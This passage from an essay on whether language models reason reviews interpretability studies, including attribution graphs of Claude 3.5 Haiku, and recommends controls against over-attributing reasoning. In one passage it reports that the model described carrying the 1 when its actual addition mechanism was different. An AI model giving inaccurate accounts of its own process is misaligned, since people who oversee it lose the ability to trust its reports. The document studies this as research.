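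Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting places in an unfamiliar alphabet, which language models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible. They accept that people have to keep track of places too, but people can look back at the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell could fairly answer that an ability that works only in a memorised alphabet isn't very general. As a simple control, researchers could ask the model which letter comes two places after W in the scrambled alphabet. If it can't answer, its failure on the analogy would be little evidence of whether it can reason by analogy. Lewis and Mitchell would have a much better case if the model answered correctly and still got the analogy wrong.

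A model can also fail because it has done too little processing. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat part of its computation as many times as the researchers choose. In one question, someone put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the "blank" were too big. After a few repetitions the model ranked "jars" higher, and after more it ranked the correct answer, "glow sticks", higher. Its weights didn't change, so the early mistake didn't show that the model was unable to answer.

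Some mistakes do come from using a familiar pattern in the wrong place. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the surgeon says, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models have given this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare this with a mistake people make. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. We wouldn't conclude that these people can't reason, only that they didn't on this occasion.

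### Valid conclusions without logic

Correct answers can mislead too. Chan and colleagues studied base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They gave the models arguments to complete, such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and checked for the valid conclusion, "Sam made dinner". They also tried a version with "Sam made dinner" as the second sentence. Here "Ann had lunch" doesn't follow, since Sam might have made dinner anyway.

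A simple rule produces both the valid and the invalid conclusions: pick the name that appears only once, then copy the words that followed it. Researchers had already found circuits in language models that do each part. Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models on 7,600 prompts of each kind, and most of the models usually completed both kinds as the rule predicts. Someone who tested only the valid arguments might find the circuit responsible and call it a circuit for logic, although it would produce invalid conclusions just as readily.

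Chan and colleagues don't count the invalid conclusions as reasoning errors, because a base model has learned to continue text, whether or not the continuation is correct. A textbook may print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, and a base model could properly do the same. On this view, a base model's successes and failures are both weak evidence of what it could do after further training. The experiment included no models with such training, so it doesn't show whether they would avoid the fallacy.

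### From Dallas to Austin

Some of the best evidence that a language model takes an intermediate step comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model trained to follow instructions. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It replaces the parts of the model that process each token separately with a dictionary of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They then traced which features promoted "Austin", which promoted those features, and so on back to the prompt. In the resulting "attribution graph", features for "Dallas" promoted features for "Texas", which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin".

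The graph describes the replacement, which reproduces Claude only imperfectly, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Claude itself.

| Change to Claude's activations | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" features weakened, and the model named other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" features weakened, but "Texas" features hardly changed |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gave answers that were not capitals |
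| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answered "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the graph for a similar question about Oakland. Swaps also worked with places that aren't U.S. states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

The California swap is better evidence than a successful patch found by distributed alignment search, which looks for any direction that produces the desired answer. This is because the transcoder learned to reproduce Claude's computation, and the researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring what happened when they changed them. But they found the California features by tracing back from "Sacramento", which may have favoured features that promote that word whatever the question. They could rule this out by making the same swap in a question about the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the features stand for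 California, the answer should become "Los Angeles".

Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". They conclude that the model took two steps and used a shortcut at the same time. The descriptions "it reasoned" and "it remembered" are therefore both partly true.

The researchers report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, they say they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. Their way of intervening also guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they put more weight on changes in the model's answers. The experiments are good evidence of an intermediate step on this prompt, but they don't show how often the model works this way.

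### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". The "rabbit" features also affected earlier words in the line. They promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like", and suppressing them changed this part of the line. The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added "green" at each token in turn. Only the change at the line break affected the last word.

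The researchers added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70 percent of the time. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", it wrote "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit." The line no longer rhymes, but it builds up to the rabbit. One line listed among the successes ends in "hare", so the feature may stand for the animal more than the word. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

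Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. The model's representation of a later word must cause it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). A model completing "The capital of Texas" might represent "Austin" before it writes "is". That could be forward planning, but it isn't backward planning, because the model would probably have written "is" anyway.

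Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an", because the word after it is "accountant". Only the largest model got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right, and the smallest two always wrote "a". In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. Multiplying such features by five made "an" much more likely where a model had failed, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Multiplying random features didn't help. The middle-sized models therefore had part of the mechanism even though they often failed the test.

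Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time, and their circuits tracked the rhyme and the approaching end of the line. But Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that a chosen word shaped the line leading up to it. This is notable because Ameisen also worked on the Claude study.

*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive and reports evidence of planning for rhymes in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. It tests whether a model prepares for a family of rhymes, whereas Hanna and Ameisen test whether it prepares for a particular word. The two results may be compatible, because a model could prepare for any word that rhymes with "light" without having chosen "night". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses probes and finds information about the rhyme at the line break in larger models, but this doesn't show that the models use it.

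In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the experiment in which researchers steered at different tokens, using four open models with at most 2.6 billion weights. He added a feature for a word at the line break and let each model write the whole line. In 703 of 720 lines, the model wrote the word immediately, and the rhyme at the end didn't change. Claude usually put the added word at the end instead.

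Jacopin also found that the position where steering works best can be misleading as evidence of planning. In his models, steering had by far the most effect at the last token before the rhyme, but random features were usually most effective there too. A feature at that position can directly influence the next word, whether or not the model has planned anything. This doesn't explain the result in Claude, where steering worked several tokens earlier.

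Jacopin couldn't make attribution graphs for these models, so he chose features by the words they promote and might have missed features for a plan. To avoid this problem, he copied all the activations at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. This is good evidence that the small models don't store the rhyme at the line break, but they could still get it from the previous line. Jacopin describes his results as a limit on where the original finding applies, not a refutation. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the full experiment on Claude because the model and the transcoder are private.

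### Adding without carrying

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes. One estimated the total and activated features for a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit. In it, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted features for a sum ending in 5. Together the two processes gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, which did not match the process they had found.

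Estimating a sum and finding its last digit can together make a reliable method, even though people might call them rules of thumb. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so if the estimate is off by less than 5, only one number fits both the estimate and the last digit. For example, if the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the only match is 95. The method works for any sum if the estimate is close enough.

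It would therefore be mechanistic chauvinism to say the model isn't reasoning because it adds without carrying. Its two intermediate results together imply the answer, which fits the working definition of reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow from each other. Memorising that 6 plus 9 ends in 5 doesn't count against it, since children memorise the same fact. Millière and Rathkopf would ask how general the method is. A stored list of complete sums would fail on a new sum, but a method that handles new sums shows competence even if it is unfamiliar.

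The feature for 6 plus 9 was active in many other contexts. In a table of astronomical observations, one period began at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where the model had to predict the end, at minute 45. It also helped the model predict the year in a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is evidence that the model uses the same step on varied problems, though again the researchers chose the examples.

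If the method's estimates become too rough for large numbers, the model should make errors of exactly 10, such as answering 85 or 105 instead of 95. These errors would show a limit on the model's ability to add, but they would also support the researchers' account of how it adds, since there is no particular reason to expect them from a model that had memorised the sums.

### Capacity and mechanism

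What a system can do is a separate question from how it does it. By late 2026, AI systems had proved major open conjectures. This refutes the claims that they could only repeat known solutions or would always fail at long, unfamiliar problems. But, as with the unit distance problem, the proofs don't show how the models found them.

Evidence about one model's mechanisms may not apply to newer models. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and current models are far more capable. We can't infer from how it adds 36 and 59 which problems current models can solve, or whether they add in the same way.

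Millière and Rathkopf point out that if reasoning is defined as something that happens in biological tissue, no computer program can reason, and no experiment could change that. They want to compare people and models at the level of algorithms instead. At that level, inferring Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas is the same procedure in a brain and in a network, and researchers can test for it in both.

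### Three philosophical positions

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes about these models to older disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Experiments can't settle all of these disagreements, but they provide evidence about some of the philosophers' claims.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, deny that language models really reason. They focus on abduction, which means inferring a likely cause from its effects, such as inferring from a wet lawn that it rained. When asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention the battery and the oil, then call the battery the most likely cause. A mechanic would say this after weighing the evidence, but according to Floridi and colleagues, the model writes it because people write explanations that way.

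Floridi and colleagues' best argument is that people's explanations are the products of reasoning, so a model that learns to imitate them will seem to reason whether it does or not. This is a good reason to distrust appearances, but it doesn't support their further claim that no reasoning happens inside the model. They base that claim on the fact that the model produces words according to learned probabilities, but a network that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin also ends by giving "Austin" a high probability. They add that a language model "proves nothing", which is no longer true. They attribute high scores partly to similar problems in the training data, which explains success on exams better than it explains proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before.

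Floridi and colleagues say that if developers added an "abduction engine", this would only confirm that today's models lack one. They therefore need to say what they would accept as abduction in an ordinary language model. Evidence that a model weighs explanations should make them reconsider. Suppose a model is diagnosing a faulty car, and the prompt adds that the headlights are bright, which counts against a weak battery. Researchers might find an internal state that represents how well a weak battery explains the facts, and show that changing this state changes the diagnosis. If the same state did this for unfamiliar machines, it would be hard to call the process mere imitation.

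Grzankowski and colleagues defend a modest willingness to attribute beliefs and desires to language models. Critics often object that a model is just predicting the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this undermines an explanation in terms of beliefs only if the two explanations compete and the critics' is better. We can explain a person's behaviour in terms of her neurons without denying that she has beliefs. The next-token explanation also fits anything a model might write, so we can't use it to predict which tasks the model will fail.

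On their view, a model has a belief in a limited sense if it has an internal state with the right content and the right effects. They start from the fact that people readily describe chatbots as having beliefs, though they accept that other evidence can overrule these descriptions. This is weak support, because people say similar things about moving triangles. They count rational deliberation among the more demanding mental phenomena, which call for more caution, so one can accept that a model has beliefs without accepting that it deliberates.

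Editing experiments are a good test of this position. The edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome worked only for certain wordings, which counts against the model having a belief about the tower's location. The case for belief would be much stronger if changing one internal state consistently changed a model's answers about location, travel and nearby buildings, regardless of wording.

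The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make the strongest claim. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes them as calling ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They start from the observation that it understands and answers questions. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and so has beliefs. In their view, answering is also an action, which requires intentions, and choosing actions to achieve goals requires reasoning. They treat these steps as reasonable inferences that strong evidence could defeat, and point out that we make the same inferences about other people without inspecting their neurons.

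This is close to Davidson's view that an interpreter has to attribute many attitudes together or none at all. It is persuasive about people because we already know that someone who has some of these attitudes usually has the rest. With a machine, whether the attitudes go together is still in question. A program with a list of a thousand cities and their state capitals reliably answers questions about capitals, but it doesn't reason about them. Cappelen and Dever can reply that ChatGPT answers far too many kinds of question for a list to explain. That is a strong reply about the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how the system reached any particular answer.

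They should become less confident if the links turned out to break often in language models, for example if a model's apparent intentions had no effect on what it did next. They should become more confident if intentions found inside a model predicted its actions in new situations. But they hold that their conclusions don't depend on the details of how ChatGPT works. They can't count evidence from inside the model in their favour if they would dismiss it when it went against them.

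## Which controls guard against over-attribution?

Evidence from inside a network supports a claim of reasoning only if the same test could have counted against the claim. Researchers use controls to make sure of this, but each control catches a particular mistake. For example, comparing a network with a random one won't reveal that a researcher tried thirty analyses and reported only the best. Announcing the analysis in advance guards against that, but it won't reveal that a supposed reasoning feature just responds to the word "therefore".

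| Mistake | Control that catches it |
|---|---|
| The method would find the same thing in a network that had learned nothing | Null model |
| The method misses a mechanism, or finds one that isn't there | Network built to run a known algorithm |
| The researcher chose the analysis or judged unclear cases knowing which result she wanted | Blind analysis and advance registration |
| The network or feature responds to a cue | Examples that separate the cue from the reasoning |
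| The explanation fits only the examples it came from | Prediction on new cases |
| The explanation is flexible enough to fit almost anything | A charge for complexity |

### Choosing a null model

A null model should lack the claimed mechanism and otherwise resemble the real network as closely as possible, so the right choice depends on the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several options:

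- Random weights everywhere show what the method finds when a network has learned nothing.
- Random blocks of layers with trained embeddings show how much the later layers add to what the embeddings already contain. Randomising a single block tests that block alone.
- A random rotation of the activations keeps all the information but mixes the units together, which tests whether individual units matter.
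- Shuffled labels show how well a probe can score by fitting noise. The network itself stays the same.
- An early checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training, tests whether the mechanism goes with the ability, provided that the network couldn't yet do the task.

Suppose one unit has activation 1 for Texan cities and 0 for Californian ones, and a second unit has the reverse. After the activations are rotated by 45 degrees, the first unit has activation 0.71 for Texas and −0.71 for California, and the second has 0.71 for both. A linear probe can still read the state as easily as before, but neither unit responds to one state alone. If a labelling method still finds a "Texas unit" after the rotation, its labels don't depend on what single units do.

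A result can pass when compared with one null model and fail when compared with another. The film-review probes scored above chance even on an untrained BERT, a problem that shuffling the labels would not have revealed.

Late checkpoints can also serve as null models, because networks sometimes lose abilities. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a small language model on web text and tested it on openings such as "Sue cried because". The model preferred "she" to "he" in 94 percent of such cases by step 925 but almost never by step 3,500, though the training text still contained evidence for the rule that the pronoun should match the name. The two checkpoints have the same design and much the same training, so a method for detecting whether a model uses this rule should find it at step 925 and not at step 3,500.

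### Networks with a known algorithm

A method that never found anything would do well against every null model. Researchers therefore also need positive controls, which are networks known to contain a mechanism the method should find.

*Tracr* (2023) describes a program that turns readable code into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Researchers therefore know exactly which algorithm the network runs, but the network looks artificial. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of its weights and activations are zero, so a method for interpreting networks that works on it may not work on trained ones.

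Their alternative is a collection of 86 small transformers trained to run chosen algorithms. During training, they swapped activations between runs in the parts of the network assigned to each step of the algorithm, and rewarded the network for responding as the algorithm would. They also swapped activations in all other parts and penalised any change in the output. Without this penalty, parts that had no role in the algorithm still affected the answers. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap had the intended result every time on a separate set of inputs.

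They then tried five automatic methods for finding circuits on these 16 networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, based on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between the two. But subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which were unusually small in these networks, possibly because of the strict training. Its low score may therefore be partly due to the benchmark, although another method that uses gradients did about as well as ACDC.

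*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counts the errors that three circuit-finding methods made on InterpBench. The methods added 0.44 to 0.85 false connections per network on average, and missed connections made up 72 to 81 percent of their errors. These results suggest that such methods are more likely to miss a mechanism than to report one that isn't there. However, training had removed everything irrelevant from these networks, so there was little the methods could wrongly include.

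Positive controls can also test the score that researchers use to judge a circuit. To compute this score, researchers usually replace all signals from outside the circuit and measure how closely the output still matches the full network's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size and checked whether the better-scoring one also gave the network's own answers more often on new prompts. For circuits that automatic methods had found in ordinary language models, the better-scoring one gave those answers less often in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method.

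In one InterpBench network, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with altered versions of it. When they replaced the signals from outside the circuit with zeros, the worse circuit scored higher in 71.7 percent of comparisons, even though it gave the network's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. When they used signals from other prompts instead, the worse circuit scored higher in only 1.1 percent of comparisons. The test is biased towards signals from other prompts, because they were also used to decide which circuit was better. Even so, a gap of 61 points is a strong reason to avoid zeros, and a researcher who studied only networks with unknown circuits could easily have missed it.

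### Blind analysis and advance registration

Pfungst's most important experiments were the ones where nobody present knew the answer. The equivalent for neural networks is to mix features from a trained network and a random one, then have people label and grade them without knowing which network each came from. A grader who expects to find reasoning may still be too generous, but she will be equally generous to both networks.

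Advance registration guards against choosing an analysis after seeing its results. Suppose a researcher can choose among 20 combinations of layer, dataset and measure, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive. If the results are independent and she tries all 20, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. She can avoid this increase by recording her choice before she sees the results, or by correcting for all 20 attempts.

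Li and Sreedhar recorded every measure, threshold and prediction before reading the data it applied to. They also set aside some training runs for a blind replication. They reported the predictions that failed, including one that failed by only 0.008. Their rules excluded cases where a change to the training text also damaged unrelated abilities, so they discarded one result that would have supported them.

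*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that registration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, because a researcher can easily run many versions until one works. The paper is responding to researchers who think registering such experiments is pointless. Its argument applies to interpretability too, since anyone with the weights can try another layer in minutes. A dishonest researcher could still run the experiment first and register it afterwards. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) helps researchers who refine their hypotheses as they go by providing uncertainty estimates that remain valid however often they check the results.

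### Examples that separate the cue from the reasoning

Li and Sreedhar's model tended to use "he" in general, so "Tom cried because" could not show whether it was following the rule. It scored 100 percent on sentences like this even after it had stopped using "she" for girls' names. The change showed up only in sentences where the rule and this tendency gave different answers. Inserting "therefore" into ordinary text tests a feature in the same way, and the chimpanzees' goggles served a similar purpose.

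Tests of two-step reasoning also need to rule out shortcuts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because Johansson is American, without working out the year. The researchers therefore kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. They also dropped questions in which a name gives away the answer, such as those asking which country the University of Washington is in. By their analysis, 85 percent of the questions in an earlier collection were open to shortcuts.

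They tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 questions, counting only cases where a model knew both facts and didn't write down the intermediate step. The best models of 2024 answered about 80 percent correctly when the intermediate step was a country, but only about 6 percent when it was a year. Averaging the two would have hidden this difference.

The question about Dallas would fail their filter because many documents mention both Dallas and Austin. So it is unsurprising that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a direct route from Dallas to Austin as well as one through Texas.

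### Prediction on new cases

New test cases are useful only if they differ from the old ones in the right way. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts linking one item to another. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some also appeared in two-step questions. The model eventually got every answer right on new combinations of facts that had appeared in such questions, but its accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact had only appeared alone.

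The researchers also checked for the intermediate step by replacing the model's activations for the intermediate item with activations for the same item from a different fact. Late in training, the model usually still gave the right answer, but it did worse when they replaced the activations with noise. This is good evidence that the model took two steps. However, it could not use every fact it knew as the second step, so a researcher who tested only new combinations of familiar steps would have overestimated how general the procedure was.

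Researchers can also use new cases to test the label on a single unit. Ji and colleagues found that pictures generated from their labels activated the matching units of an image classifier 86 percent of the time on average, compared with 58 percent for an older labelling method that used the same vocabulary. The comparison favours their method because it uses the same test to discard bad labels.

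### Charging for complexity

A complicated explanation can fit many networks by luck. One way to allow for this is to halve the explanation's starting probability for every bit needed to write it down.

Suppose a network can name the state capital for each of a thousand American cities. Specifying one of 50 states, or one of 50 capitals, takes log₂ 50, or about 5.64 bits, so a list that pairs each city directly with a capital takes about 5,640 bits. The two-step explanation uses a list of the same length to pair cities with states, plus about 280 bits to pair states with capitals. If the network only answers questions about capitals, the two-step explanation is longer. But if it can also name the largest city in the state, the direct explanation grows by another 5,640 bits and the two-step one by only about 280, which makes the two-step explanation shorter.

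The penalty therefore favours a two-step explanation only when the same intermediate step helps with several kinds of question. Even then, the network may not use two steps, since training doesn't always find the shortest method. The penalty should also cover any alignment map that the explanation depends on.

### Weighing reasoning against a cue

Passing a test is strong evidence of reasoning only if systems that follow cues usually fail it. Bayes' rule puts this as

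odds after the test = odds before × (chance of the result if it reasons ÷ chance of the result if it follows a cue)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the odds that a feature tracks reasoning rather than a cue are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. If 95 percent of reasoning features and 90 percent of cue features would pass a test, passing it multiplies the odds by 95/90, or about 1.06, and raises the probability to 21 percent. If 80 percent of reasoning features and 10 percent of cue features would pass another test, passing that one instead multiplies the odds by 8 and raises the probability to 67 percent.

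Passing the usual test of a label is only weak evidence that a feature represents deduction, because a detector for the word "therefore" would pass nearly as often. Failing the test can be more informative. If 5 percent of reasoning features and 10 percent of cue detectors fail, a failure halves the odds that the feature is a reasoning feature, while a pass raises them by only about 6 percent.

Researchers can multiply the ratios from several tests only if the tests are independent. If three versions of the second test all contain the same overlooked cue, a cue detector that passes one will pass them all, so together they multiply the odds by close to 8 rather than by 8 × 8 × 8 = 512.

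Researchers could use positive controls to replace the invented percentages with measured ones. They could build fifty small networks that take an intermediate step and fifty that rely on a cue, then count how many of each kind pass. How well the results apply to the model under study would still depend on how closely the small networks resemble it.

### Agents and devices

A similar comparison can show whether a system is better described as pursuing a goal. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) start from Dennett's intentional stance. They define a device by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal its actions serve. They give the two kinds of description equal prior odds, then compare how probable each makes the observed actions.

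The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and the square in front of it, while an agent heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower value means a better fit. Each point of difference changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

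| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Hundreds of millions to 1 for a device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

Comparing only two explanations can mislead, as the last row shows. The random path is assigned a 92 percent probability of having come from a device, although neither description fits it. An explanation that gave each of the four moves a probability of ¼ would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 and beat both. A comparison of "reasons" with "follows a cue" should likewise include other possibilities, such as a memorised answer or a mixture of methods.

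Orseau and colleagues also noticed that the comparison could become too charitable. A description of an agent only has to state its goal, not its planning, whereas a description of a device has to spell out its reactions. If the comparison also penalizes devices for computing time, everything may look like an agent. To correct for this, they suggest counting the length of each goal twice.

The test for whether a system invites the intentional stance applies to behaviour, so it can't show how the system chooses its actions. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go at a high level without searching ahead. It passes because "it wants to win at the game of go" is far shorter than a list of its weights. That may be the best description of what the network does, but it isn't evidence that the network plans.

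### Testing for two steps

Someone who wants to know whether a language model answers questions like the one about Dallas in two steps could combine the controls as follows:

1. Write down the rival explanations, including a direct link, a guess from part of the question, and two routes at once. Record what each predicts before running any tests.
2. Choose cities that rarely appear in the same text as their state's capital. Check that the model knows both facts separately and can't guess the answer when the city is missing.
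3. Build two small networks, one that goes through the state and one that uses a list. Continue only if the method can tell them apart.
4. Apply the method to the model with random weights, and to an early checkpoint that knows the facts but can't yet answer the two-step questions.
5. Take the model's activations for "California" from an unrelated sentence and put them in place of those for "Texas". The answer should change to "Sacramento", or to "Los Angeles" if the question asks for the largest city. Check that the same kind of search can't find a swap that produces "Boise".
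6. Repeat the swaps on cities and wordings set aside at the start.

Again with invented numbers, suppose two steps and a direct link start out equally likely. Swaps meant to produce "Sacramento" might work in 90 percent of models that take two steps and 45 percent of those with a direct link, since activations for California may make its capital more likely anyway. Success therefore doubles the odds of two steps. Swaps meant to produce "Los Angeles" might work in 80 and 10 percent, so success multiplies the odds by 8. Together the factors give 16, but both swaps use the same activations, so it is safer to count only the 8, which makes the probability of two steps 8/9, or 89 percent. If the swaps work for some cities and not others, the model may have both routes, and the researcher should report how often each one produces the answer.

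Starting odds of 50-50 would be too generous for some models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, on questions that stated three birth years and three links between people. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The best models got about half right, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt included 500 tokens of other text. The strongest current models are far more capable, so the starting odds have to be set separately for each model.

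### What to report, and what it costs

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state which behaviour they are explaining, on which inputs, which explanations they considered and how they measured error. They should also report:

- how badly even the best explanation fits
- whether the evidence singles out one explanation, and if not, all those that remain
- how much the result varies with random seeds, datasets and choices of analysis
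- how the result compares with null models, and which ones
- whether the claim is about description, prediction or causes, and which alternatives remain open

The paper argues that this need not take much compute, because researchers don't have to retrain the model, several null models need a single run or less, and 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. The argument is convincing for probes, which are quick to train, but less so for sparse autoencoders, because a researcher would have to train a new one on each of the 20 random networks.

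The paper itself calls correcting for random weights "a low bar". A network that has learned to recognise the word "therefore" differs from a random one, so it could pass the comparison without reasoning. To rule out a cue as the explanation, researchers need a comparison network that has learned the cue.

Another objection is that strict rules could stifle exploration. The paper exempts exploratory work, and registration allows it if the researcher labels it as such. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues for a shared system for checking such research, but it also calls for minimal guidelines rather than a checklist of correctness. These limits are reasonable, but under them a feature found during exploration should not be called a "reasoning feature" in a paper's title until someone has tested it.

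Engineers may care more about whether an explanation is useful than whether it is true. If a monitor catches more misbehaviour than the alternatives, it is worth having even if nobody knows what its features represent. But testing usefulness requires controls too, since a random feature might work just as well. And a monitor's success wouldn't justify the claim that the model reasons.

### Current practice

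*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, reports that many methods still lack adequate comparisons with simple baselines such as random activations, and that the field has no standard way to evaluate explanations. Lan and colleagues also find no widely accepted and enforced standard.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten prominent papers. By their criteria, none included a test that could prove its causal assumptions wrong, though three had something close. They found no section setting out such assumptions in 30 more papers, but the people who coded these papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and don't claim they are typical.

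Their standard also excludes some studies that used controls. They give no credit to Bricken and colleagues' study, which introduced the DNA feature and compared its features with those of a network with shuffled weights.

Some recent work combines controls. *MechRL* (2026) checks whether each circuit contains the previously identified parts, whether removing it destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size does as well. Passing these checks is good evidence that a circuit matters to the behaviour, but calling it a reasoning circuit also requires ruling out that it only responds to a cue.
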